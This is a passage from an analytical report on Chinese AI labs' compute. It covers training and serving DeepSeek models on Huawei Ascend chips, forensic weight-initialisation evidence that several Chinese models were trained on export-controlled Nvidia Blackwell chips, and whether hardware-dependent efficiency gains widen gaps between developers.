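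Most of that difference comes from the chip. The 910B has a much lower 16-bit peak than the H800 and no FP8 units. The two MFU figures may also count operations differently. Multiplications by the active parameters account for only about 57 trillion operations per second per NPU, or 15% of one 910C die's peak. To reach its MFU figure, Huawei must have included a lot of attention arithmetic or used one of the slower versions of the 910B. The token rate doesn't have this uncertainty.

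In Huawei's own tests, the finished model was about as good as DeepSeek-R1. It scored 81.3% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%, and 64.3% on a coding benchmark, against R1's 65.9%.

### Training outside Huawei

DeepSeek's first reported attempt to train a model on Ascend chips failed. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use the chips for its next model, but that it could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software.

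The account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the Pangu papers. Huawei had adapted its models to the chip and could change any layer of the software. DeepSeek was trying to move a different design to it, and the 910 series could not run DeepSeek's FP8 recipe.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since said that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on Chinese accelerators. This is the company's own account, and comparing the run with Huawei's would require figures for speed and interruptions.

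In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a local team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes Huawei as the team's leader. *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, calls the work a third-party project, meaning DeepSeek did not run it, and lists two research institutes and a university as Huawei's partners.

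The team updated all of the model's parameters for more than 1,500 steps and reported no skipped steps or invalid numbers. MFU settled at 34.9%, and each step took 27 seconds. For the final stage, the team wrote 3,000 examples of mathematical modelling problems, and the model's score on one test of that skill rose by more than five percentage points.

This was a real test of the software, because training V4 requires a backward pass for each of its new kinds of attention. But at 27 seconds per step, 1,500 steps take only about 11 hours. Based on the MFU and the chip's peak speed, the run processed at most about 36 billion tokens, or about 0.25% of V3's pretraining data. It provides little evidence about whether the same cluster could run for two months.

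### Serving DeepSeek's models on Ascend

Ascend chips have a stronger record in serving models. In 2025, Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper reported that a 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second when running DeepSeek-R1 in INT8, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 tokens per second per H800. The two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth, so similar results are plausible.

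When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software ran them properly on the first day. Shan and colleagues found that when V4 came out in April 2026, Huawei's software also ran it properly on the first day, while AMD's took weeks to become usable. Huawei published kernels, benchmark figures and a tuning guide. DeepSeek has served part of its official traffic on Ascend chips since the day V4 was released.

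Shan and colleagues also examined a timing record of V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 950DTs. The chips ran the shared expert (the one that every token uses) entirely while the routed experts were running, so it added no time. This shows that the model works on Ascend chips, but not that its speed is competitive. In June the group was still preparing a like-for-like comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200.

#### DeepSeek's production figures

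On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, as part of its serving software DeepInfer. V4.1 Flash, released in September, has 552 billion parameters. It activates about 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek's announcement gave figures from live operation on 950DTs, in a machine whose model name suggests a domain of 128 chips:

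- The average prompt was 98,000 tokens long.
- The median time to the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds.
- Each user then received 138 tokens per second.
- Each card earned 118 yuan per hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, or about $17.60.

The system processed only a small part of the average 98,000-token prompt during the 277-millisecond wait. DeepSeek stores the results of earlier processing in a cache, so when a user sends the same document or conversation again, the system calculates only what is new. According to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, by the technology blogger 大G看科技 (2026), 97.2% of the input came from the cache. The average prompt therefore contained about 2,700 new tokens.

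The cache also affects revenue. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones. The blogger calculates that a card processing 26,000 new tokens per second would handle 93.7 million an hour and earn 93.7 yuan. If those were the 2.8% of input not in the cache, the card would serve 3.35 billion input tokens in that hour and earn 158.8 yuan. The calculation assumes full load and leaves out generating answers, but it shows that revenue depends heavily on customers' habits. The gain from caching carries over to other chips, though it requires a large storage system.

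DeepSeek's table had a second column for an unnamed competing chip.

| | Ascend 950DT | Competing chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per card | 26,000 | 78,000 | 33% |
| Revenue per card-hour, yuan | 117.9 | 318.1 | 37% |

赵 infers from DeepInfer's hardware requirements that the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. If so, the 950DT did fairly well for its specifications, since it has 22% of the B200's peak 8-bit compute and half its memory bandwidth. As with the attention kernels, DeepSeek's software seems to use the Ascend chip at least as fully as the Nvidia one.

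These are one company's figures for one model, from two hours on one afternoon. The revenue estimate assumes a load of 80%, which DeepSeek did not measure, and does not subtract costs. As 大G看科技 points out, the Ascend card is the better investment only if buying and running it costs less than 37% of what the competitor does, and DeepSeek published no costs.

#### The $38 figure from October

When DeepSeek first released DeepInfer on 20 October, it reported revenue of $38 per card-hour, more than twice the $17.60 for Ascend. Whether the two figures are comparable depends on what each includes.

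| | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash | V4.1 Flash |
| Prices | Off-peak | Off-peak |
| Chip | Not disclosed | Ascend 950DT |
| Workload | A cluster processing 155 trillion tokens a day | Two hours of long, mostly cached prompts |
| Revenue per card-hour | $38 | $17.60 |

The prices match. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.003 per million cached ones, the December prices converted to dollars. The model is also the same, apart from possible updates. But 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* notes that DeepSeek did not fully disclose the hardware in the October cluster or the share of traffic that customers paid for. DeepInfer runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the cluster may have contained either or both.

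The 37% from DeepSeek's December table is a better estimate of how an Ascend chip compares with an Nvidia one, because DeepSeek presented both columns as a comparison. Dividing $17.60 by $38 gives 46%, but that figure doesn't measure how the chips compare.

### Why serving came before pretraining

Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Chinese chip makers had succeeded in serving models but were struggling with training, which is much more complex. One reason is that hardware failures disrupt training more than serving. If a serving machine breaks down, its users' requests go to another machine and the rest of the system keeps running. In pretraining, all chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip stops thousands, and the run resumes from its last saved copy.

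Such failures are common even on mature hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A less reliable chip would interrupt a run of that size more often, and each restart loses the work done since the last save. Numerical faults also do more harm in training than in serving, because a wrong number can enter the weights and affect everything afterwards instead of spoiling a single answer.

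Number formats were another obstacle until the Ascend 950. Earlier chips could serve a model converted to INT8 but could not run DeepSeek's FP8 training recipe.

Training also takes more software. Developers need only forward-pass kernels to serve a model, but to train it they also need a backward kernel for each operation and an optimizer that works across thousands of chips. DeepInfer contains only the forward kernels. Researchers developing a new model also constantly try new operations, and each one needs reasonably fast kernels before they can test it at scale. DeepSeek's September release of TileLang for Ascend should help with this more than a finished set of kernels would.

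Supply also matters, because a company can start serving with one machine and add more as they arrive, while pretraining ties up thousands of matching chips for months. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American officials have an interest in a low estimate, but Huawei had to divide whatever it made among many customers.

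### Chips designed with DeepSeek's models in mind

The models also influence the chips. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 papers include requests to chip makers, and the Ascend 950 supports power-of-two scales like those used in V3.1. Shan and colleagues consider V4's architecture partly designed for serving on Ascend.

Press reports, which give few details, say DeepSeek also advises Huawei directly on future chips and plans to train V5, its next major model, on the Ascend 950. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) cites a report in The Information, an American technology publication, that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters in September, planned one with 8 trillion, and would rely on Chinese chips, especially Ascend, for future training. 赵 also cites several sources for the plan to train the next generation of models on Ascend, which 赵 calls far harder than serving them. DeepSeek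 has not yet announced a completed pretraining run on these chips.

On paper, Huawei's hardware is sufficient. A 950DT has half the H800's peak FP8 throughput, so about 4,050 of them would match the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 system would connect 8,192 of these chips and could repeat V3's pretraining in 27 days, if DeepSeek reached the same utilization and nothing broke. V5 will presumably need many times more arithmetic than V3 did, which would require either several of these systems or a much longer run.

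Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028, and possibly by 2027. The Ascend ports and the December figures make that credible for serving. For pretraining, the forecast depends on whether a large cluster of 950s can run for months without the instability that reportedly ended DeepSeek's attempt in 2025.

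## Evidence that Chinese labs used export-controlled Blackwell chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so V3 is good evidence of what a lab can do with a restricted chip. DeepSeek's V4 and several other Chinese models of 2026 very probably began training on Blackwell chips, so their cost and quality don't measure what the same engineers could have done without those chips.

Many developers don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable sign of the chips used for more than 40% of models. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a method for identifying the chip from a model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, matched six recent models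 from four Chinese companies to Blackwell.

### How a chip leaves a trace in the weights

Before training begins, software fills a model's weight matrices with random numbers. PyTorch computes them from a starting number, called the seed, using an algorithm called Philox. The same seed and settings always give the same numbers, so engineers can repeat an experiment.

The chip affects where these numbers go. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that a GPU uses many threads at once to fill a large matrix. Each thread has its own fixed list of random numbers, and positions along the matrix are assigned to the threads in turn. The table shows the first eight weights with four threads and with three. B2 is the second number on thread B's list.

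| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |

Only the first three weights match. On a real chip, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM when the matrix is large enough, so the arrangement depends on the number of SMs.

| Chip | SMs | Threads | Thread that fills weight number 1,000,000 |
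|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (server module), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | 188,992 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | 90,688 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | 66,112 |

Training then changes most of the weights but leaves some almost unchanged. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers usually reserve a few tokens for later use. If a token never appears in the training text, its row keeps its starting values almost exactly. In the rest of the model, each final weight is its starting value plus the changes from training, so the final weights remain faintly correlated with the starting ones.

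A faint correlation is enough if there are many weights to compare. Its strength, measured in standard deviations of random noise (sigma), is roughly

strength = correlation × √(number of weights)

A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 weights comes to 1 sigma, which means nothing. Over 100 million weights it comes to 100 sigma.

*SeedPrints*, a separate paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that the seed used to set a model's starting values gives the untrained model small biases in its predictions, and that these remain detectable throughout training. The paper's method can identify seeds but not chips.

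### The search

DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread count to find the one that best reproduced the traces in each model. He then tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights he had left out of the search.

With so many attempts, some combination will fit fairly well by luck. The best of n random attempts reaches about √(2 ln n) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion attempts. DePue puts it at about 8. His strongest matches for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test he reports reached 20. Luck cannot explain matches that strong, but sigma values do not measure other sources of error, such as a different chip that arranges the numbers in the same way.

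DePue also tried only a small fraction of the possible seeds. PyTorch accepts 64-bit seeds, and there are about three million times as many of these as the combinations he tried. He probably succeeded because engineers like short, memorable numbers. He would be unlikely to find a long random seed, so the lack of a match is not evidence that a laboratory used other chips.

### Six models from four companies

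| Company | Last model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, 148 SMs); V4-Pro (April 2026, 152 SMs) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026, 152 SMs); Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026, 152 SMs) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, 148 SMs) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, 152 SMs) |

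The six models may come from only five training runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and could be K3 with more post-training. The table also leaves out Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3. Moonshot built it on weights from its Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300.

These are release dates, so the companies must have had the chips earlier. *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026) wrongly treats these dates as the period when training began. DePue estimates that V4-Flash took six to eight weeks to train, and post-training followed, so DeepSeek was probably using Blackwell chips by February 2026.

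DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched their disclosures every time. One was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia says it used GB200s for one phase of training, and the weights match 152 SMs.

He also ran standard PyTorch on real chips. SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну* (2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, including 445 that were identical to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training.

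### How large the clusters were

DePue estimated the size of each cluster from the amount of computation the training run needed. He assumed the chips ran at 35% utilization for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash.

| Training run | Fewest chips | Most likely number | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000 to 2,500 | 6,000 |
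| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100 to 1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000 to 1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500 to 600 | 2,000 |

The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This is a weaker check than it looks, because V3's actual utilization happened to match the 35% that DePue assumes, and utilization on Blackwell could be quite different. When Nvidia trained V3's architecture, its first GB200 result was 24% of the chip's 16-bit peak, and its later GB300 result was 66%. At 24%, the clusters would have to be about 1.5 times as large as DePue estimates, and at 66% about half as large.

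SecurityLab gives higher estimates of about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five runs. DePue's best estimates in the table total 6,600 to 9,250. He has little confidence in any of these numbers, but even the low ends of his ranges are in the hundreds, more than a laboratory could assemble from a few stray servers.

DePue estimated the cost from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, for use by the Chinese company ByteDance, would cost more than $2.5 billion. That is roughly $70,000 per chip, or $150 million to $200 million for the largest cluster and more than $500 million for all five. Renting the chips for a two-month run would have cost much less.

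### What the weights leave open

#### An AMD chip with half its units switched off

AMD's MI300X can produce the same arrangement of numbers. It normally uses 304 processing units, but an operator can limit it to 148 or 152, and DePue confirmed that it then fills a matrix in the same order as a Blackwell chip.

Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results for one calculation, so DePue used it to tell them apart. In V4-Flash, he found 377 values for which the results differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, so he could not rule out AMD for those.

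He still thinks AMD chips are an improbable explanation, since their operator would have gained nothing from limiting every MI300X to 148 or 152 units and would have lost about half of its processing power. The MI300X also needs a US licence for export to China. If one of the five models came from AMD chips, its developer would still have used controlled hardware, though not Blackwell.

#### From starting weights to training

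A match identifies the chip that generated the starting weights, but a laboratory could generate them on one cluster and copy them to another for training. DePue's report states that the match "supports, without proving, the inference" that training also ran on Blackwell chips.

That inference is probably right, because generating the weights takes little time and a developer would naturally do it on the cluster that is about to train the model. It is also supported by the 24 known cases, in all of which the chip that generated the weights was consistent with what the developer had disclosed. However, 24 successes in 24 attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, and these developers had no reason to disguise their hardware, since they had made it public.

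Labs can now easily disguise which chips they used by generating a model's starting weights on the host processor, on an old GPU, or with a long random seed. The method will therefore probably work less well on models whose training began after it was published.

#### Replication

The weights are public, so anyone with access to a Blackwell chip can check the main result. DePue published scripts and sample rows for five models, including V3. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) points out that running DePue's own scripts is not an independent replication. SecurityLab reported on 16 November that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings. A full replication would extract the rows from the original models and repeat the search with new code.

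Jones also notes that PyTorch's documentation does not guarantee the same random numbers across versions and platforms, so anyone replicating the result has to specify the software as well as the seed. Such differences could make a true match fail, but they are very unlikely to produce 445 rows that are correct to the last bit.

DePue went further in his post announcing the work than in his report, claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) calls the evidence circumstantial. The evidence about which chip created V4-Flash's weights is close to conclusive, but the evidence about the rest of the training is indirect for all six models.

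### Allegations by officials and DeepSeek's own software

US officials had accused two of the four companies before DePue published. According to Jones, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips. The official did not disclose how the government knew. Owen cites a statement by White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, based on US intelligence, that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. In July, Ferreira (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the government believed Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds.

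Officials who favour tighter controls have a motive to make such claims, and they published no evidence. But DePue's analysis reached the same conclusion about both companies without using the officials' information. For MiniMax and Ant Group, the weights are the main evidence.

Ferreira adds that Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. A Chinese lab with Blackwell chips may also want to hide them from its own government. This could explain why a company that disclosed its H800s would not name the chips that replaced them.

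DeepSeek's software also suggests that it has had some access to Blackwell chips. Its matrix-multiplication and attention programs support Blackwell, and so does its serving software, DeepInfer. Programmers need Blackwell chips to tune such programs, but a few rented servers would be enough. DeepSeek also gives its software away, and many users outside China have Blackwell chips, so it had reason to support them whatever it trained on. DeepSeek's December comparison with Ascend is stronger evidence, if the business reporter 赵 is right that the unnamed competitor was a B200 or GB200. It suggests that DeepSeek has served V4.1 Flash on Blackwell, or at least tested it thoroughly, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained the model there.

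### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls it an open secret that Blackwell reaches China, "whether physically or virtually". Sending a Blackwell chip to China without a US licence is illegal, and Unemployment Labs knows of no reported licences. Selling one to a Chinese-owned company in another country also requires a licence. But until the remote-access rule of November 2026, it was generally legal for a Chinese company to rent time on chips that a foreign company owned and operated abroad.

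DePue states in his report that his findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the rules. The model weights would be the same in any of these cases.

#### Remote use

Chinese labs could have trained all six models on rented chips. Owen cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025. The five training runs together would need about 3% of those chips, although many of them were probably Hoppers and Chinese companies rented only some of them. The 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance are about four times the total that all five runs needed, according to DePue's best estimates.

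The new rule has made renting these chips harder. Even MiniMax's estimated 500 to 600 chips exceed its limit of about 333 B200s per data centre, so an exporter that knew of such a use would now need a licence.

#### Smuggling

There is also good evidence of smuggling, but most of the documented cases involve Hopper chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to Barmann, Bloomberg reported that Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore partner of Nvidia, bought 22 Dell servers with H800s and was involved in smuggling chips to a data centre in Shanghai. At eight chips per server, that is 176 H800s, which is far too few to train V4, and H800s are Hopper chips, not Blackwell. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang,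 2026) found that Nvidia chips had also reached universities on a US blacklist.

The most specific claim about smuggled Blackwell chips came from The Information in December 2025. Its unnamed sources said that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand of them. Intermediaries had supposedly installed servers in countries where sales were legal, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and found the story far-fetched. DePue's estimates for V4 are consistent with the number of chips in this account, but equally so whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

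#### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

The largest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. It could legally have rented the chips to Chinese customers from data centres outside China, but US officials suspect that some of them went to China.

*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) describes the dispute over what Nvidia knew. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Nvidia stresses that it did so voluntarily. The government had not put Megaspeed on its blacklist or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

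Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime chief executive, left the company in November 2026 amid a scandal over his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On 1 December, two House committees interviewed him in private for 11 hours. In a prepared statement, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so.

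According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang then agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which he had previously denied. The committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling to the company. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 2025. Those letters should show whether the government warned Nvidia about particular customers.

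Huang's admission establishes that diversion happened, but as Meeks reported it, Huang did not say which chips or buyers were involved. Barmann suggests that the weight analysis points to Megaspeed as a possible source of the Blackwell chips, but a thread count cannot show who supplied a chip, and nothing published so far connects Megaspeed to any of the six models.

### The laboratories that still match Hopper

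Other large Chinese developers do not appear to have switched to Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which fits the company's claim that it trained the model on other accelerators but does not prove it.

The data don't support treating these companies as a natural experiment in which five laboratories work without Blackwell, four work with it, and any difference in their models measures how much the chip helps.

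- A Hopper match dates from a model's starting weights. If a company continues training an old model on new chips, most of the weights still match the old ones, as they do in Kimi K2.7-Code.
- DePue can read only open models, and a company may keep its strongest model closed. A Hopper match for Alibaba's newest readable model does not mean that Alibaba has no Blackwell chips.
- The companies also differ in money, data, staff and number of chips. A richer or more ambitious laboratory is more likely to obtain Blackwell chips and would probably build better models anyway.

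Laboratories that used Hopper chips did not necessarily comply with the controls. The H800, H100 and H200 all have 132 SMs and leave the same pattern. Chinese companies could buy H800s without a licence until 23 October 2023, when the US government put its new licence requirement for Nvidia's data-centre chips into effect ahead of schedule, but the H100 has needed a licence since 2022.

Comparing each company's models before and after it switched chips avoids some of these problems. Ant Group's models come closest to a controlled comparison because it released Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.1-flash only two months apart, but it may have changed the data and training method along with the chips. DeepSeek changed nearly everything between V3 and V4-Pro, including the model's size, attention mechanism and number formats.

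Hopper chips were still good enough in 2026 for Chinese companies to start and release new models, including Kimi K2.5 and Ling-3.0-flash, whose developers later switched to Blackwell. A lab with older chips can also use more of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies with access to H200s could match the performance of top American AI supercomputers at about 50% higher training cost.

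V4-Pro probably did not require Blackwell. At 35% of its 16-bit peak, a GB300 performs 875 trillion operations per second, while V3's H800s averaged 343 trillion. The work of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips would therefore have taken about 5,100 to 6,400 H800s over the same period. DeepSeek may well have had that many suitable Hopper chips, since SemiAnalysis put its access at around 50,000 Hoppers of all kinds. DeepSeek also trained V4's experts with FP8 multiplication, which Hopper supports. But using most of its best Hopper chips for one run would have left fewer for experiments and serving users, and DeepSeek would probably have had to train a smaller model or release V4 later.

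## Whether hardware-dependent gains widen the gap between developers

A laboratory that has to use Hopper chips pays more than its competitors for the same work. A stronger claim is that it also falls further behind each year, because new efficiency gains keep arriving on chips it can't buy. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A substantial share of new efficiency gains needs the newest chips.
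2. Some developers cannot get those chips.
3. Software on other chips cannot supply the same gains.
4. So the gap in effective compute between these developers and the leaders grows.

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer can perform, multiplied by how efficiently its techniques use each operation. A developer can double it by buying twice as many chips or by finding a training method that needs half the arithmetic.

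### Premise 1: new gains need the newest chips

DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs on both the H200 and the GB300, so comparing its performance on the two can show how much a chip generation helps. The comparison has to hold response speed fixed, because any chip can process more tokens in total if each user waits longer.

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures chips at many response speeds. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the benchmark's newest test, which replays recorded sessions of the coding assistant Claude Code. In the V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input came from a cache.

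SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* puts the GB300 at 82,770 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 103 tokens per second, and at 6,029 when each receives 234. It lists no H200 result at either speed. The H200 figures in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* come from an older test, with about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, in which the chip processed 311 to 370 tokens per second while each user received 13 to 26. The more than 200-fold lead that these figures would give the GB300 is meaningless, because the GB300's total consists mostly of cached tokens that it did not have to process again.

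The best available ratios come from Nvidia, which ran both chips through the Claude Code test. It reports that the GB300 rack delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on V4-Pro, at as little as a tenth of the cost per token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*, a large cloud company pays $2.31 an hour to own a GB300 and $1.22 to own an H200. A tenfold advantage per dollar therefore means about 19 times the throughput per chip.

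"Up to" refers to the response speed that most favours the GB300, and Nvidia wants to sell its newer chip. Quilici and colleagues found the H200 competitive per dollar with the B200 when a system serves few users at once. The newer chips' advantage per dollar therefore ranges from almost nothing to about tenfold, depending on the load.

Memory explains much of that range. With V4-Pro's experts in MXFP4, eight H200s have about 278 gigabytes left for users' stored context, while eight B300s have about 1,454. When the context no longer fits, the system has to fetch it from the host's memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that delays on the H200 become unreasonable as the number of users grows.

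A separate test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis points the same way. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts how many coding agents a system can serve at a fixed speed, and finds a "step change" from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia says the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 in this test, at the strictest speed target of 180 tokens per second. However, Nvidia tuned the Blackwell systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warns that it may have more room to improve. The demanding speed target also inflates the ratio, because a chip that can barely reach 180 tokens per second serves very few agents at that speed. The ratio grows without limit as the target approaches the older chip's maximum speed.

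#### Format, links and the chip itself

The speedup is easiest to divide among its hardware causes when the model is reading prompts. vLLM (2026) reports that, with prompts of 2,000 tokens, a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack read input for DeepSeek-R1 eight times as fast as an H200, and 14% faster than a B300 in an eight-GPU server. The GB300 and B300 are closely related Blackwell chips, so the 14% is roughly the effect of the larger NVLink domain. The chip and the number format account for the remaining factor of seven. The GB300's 8-bit peak is 2.5 times the H200's, which leaves a factor of 2.8, close to the threefold advantage of FP4 over FP8 on the GB300. This breakdown assumes that the Blackwell chips ran in FP4 and the H200 in FP8.

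The split looks different when a model writes an answer for one user, because memory bandwidth sets the limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates this limit for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For each new token, the chips must read 42 gigabytes of weights if they are stored in 8 bits, or 21 gigabytes in 4 bits. Eight H200s with 8-bit weights could write at most about 910 tokens per second, and eight B200s with 4-bit weights about 3,050. Faster memory accounts for a factor of 1.67 and the shorter format for a factor of 2. But Hopper chips such as the H200 can also store weights in 4 bits, so only the factor of 1.67 depends on the newer chip.

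With many users, links between chips matter much more. SemiAnalysis compared the GB300 rack with eight-GPU B300 servers on V4-Pro in the Claude Code test. The rack's throughput per chip was about four times the servers' at the lowest response speed compared, 2.9 times at 155 tokens per second and 1.5 times at 220. Some of the lead probably comes from software, because the best rack configurations use separate groups of chips for reading and writing.

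The links between chips can even matter more than having a newer chip. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T — B300 vs GB200 NVL72*, which uses 8,000-token prompts, the older GB200 in its rack processed 4.1 times as many tokens per chip as the B300 when each user received 105 tokens per second. But the B300 was ahead at 154 tokens per second. On the MiniMax-M3 model, Quilici and colleagues also found that eight-GPU servers outperformed the racks per dollar, partly because nobody had yet written well-tuned kernels for spreading that model over many chips.

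| Task | Newer chip, same format | Shorter format | Larger NVLink domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, R1 (GB300 and H200) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.14 |
| Writing for one user, GLM-5, calculated limit (B200 and H200) | 1.67 | 2, also possible on Hopper | Not used |
| Coding agents, V4-Pro (GB300 and B300) | About the same chip | Same format | 1.5 to about 4 |

#### Training

The advantage per dollar is much smaller in training. A GB300 has 2.5 times the H200's peak speed at 16 and 8 bits and costs 1.9 times as much per hour. If both chips reach the same utilization, a run on H200s costs about a third more, somewhat below the 50% that the Institute for Progress estimates. Four-bit training would raise the GB300's advantage, but the extra tokens needed to make up for lost accuracy would cancel part of it.

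Portable gains have been far larger over similar periods. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, better algorithms and data cut the requirement eightfold in two years, roughly the time between chip generations. Epoch's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time implies a reduction of between 3-fold and 28-fold over two years, and even the low end exceeds the hardware gain per dollar.

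Even portable gains help some developers more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and added estimates from other studies. Together, these explained a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, while Epoch's method implied 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the Transformer architecture, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computation. A technique like this runs on any chip but gives a larger gain to developers who have more of them.

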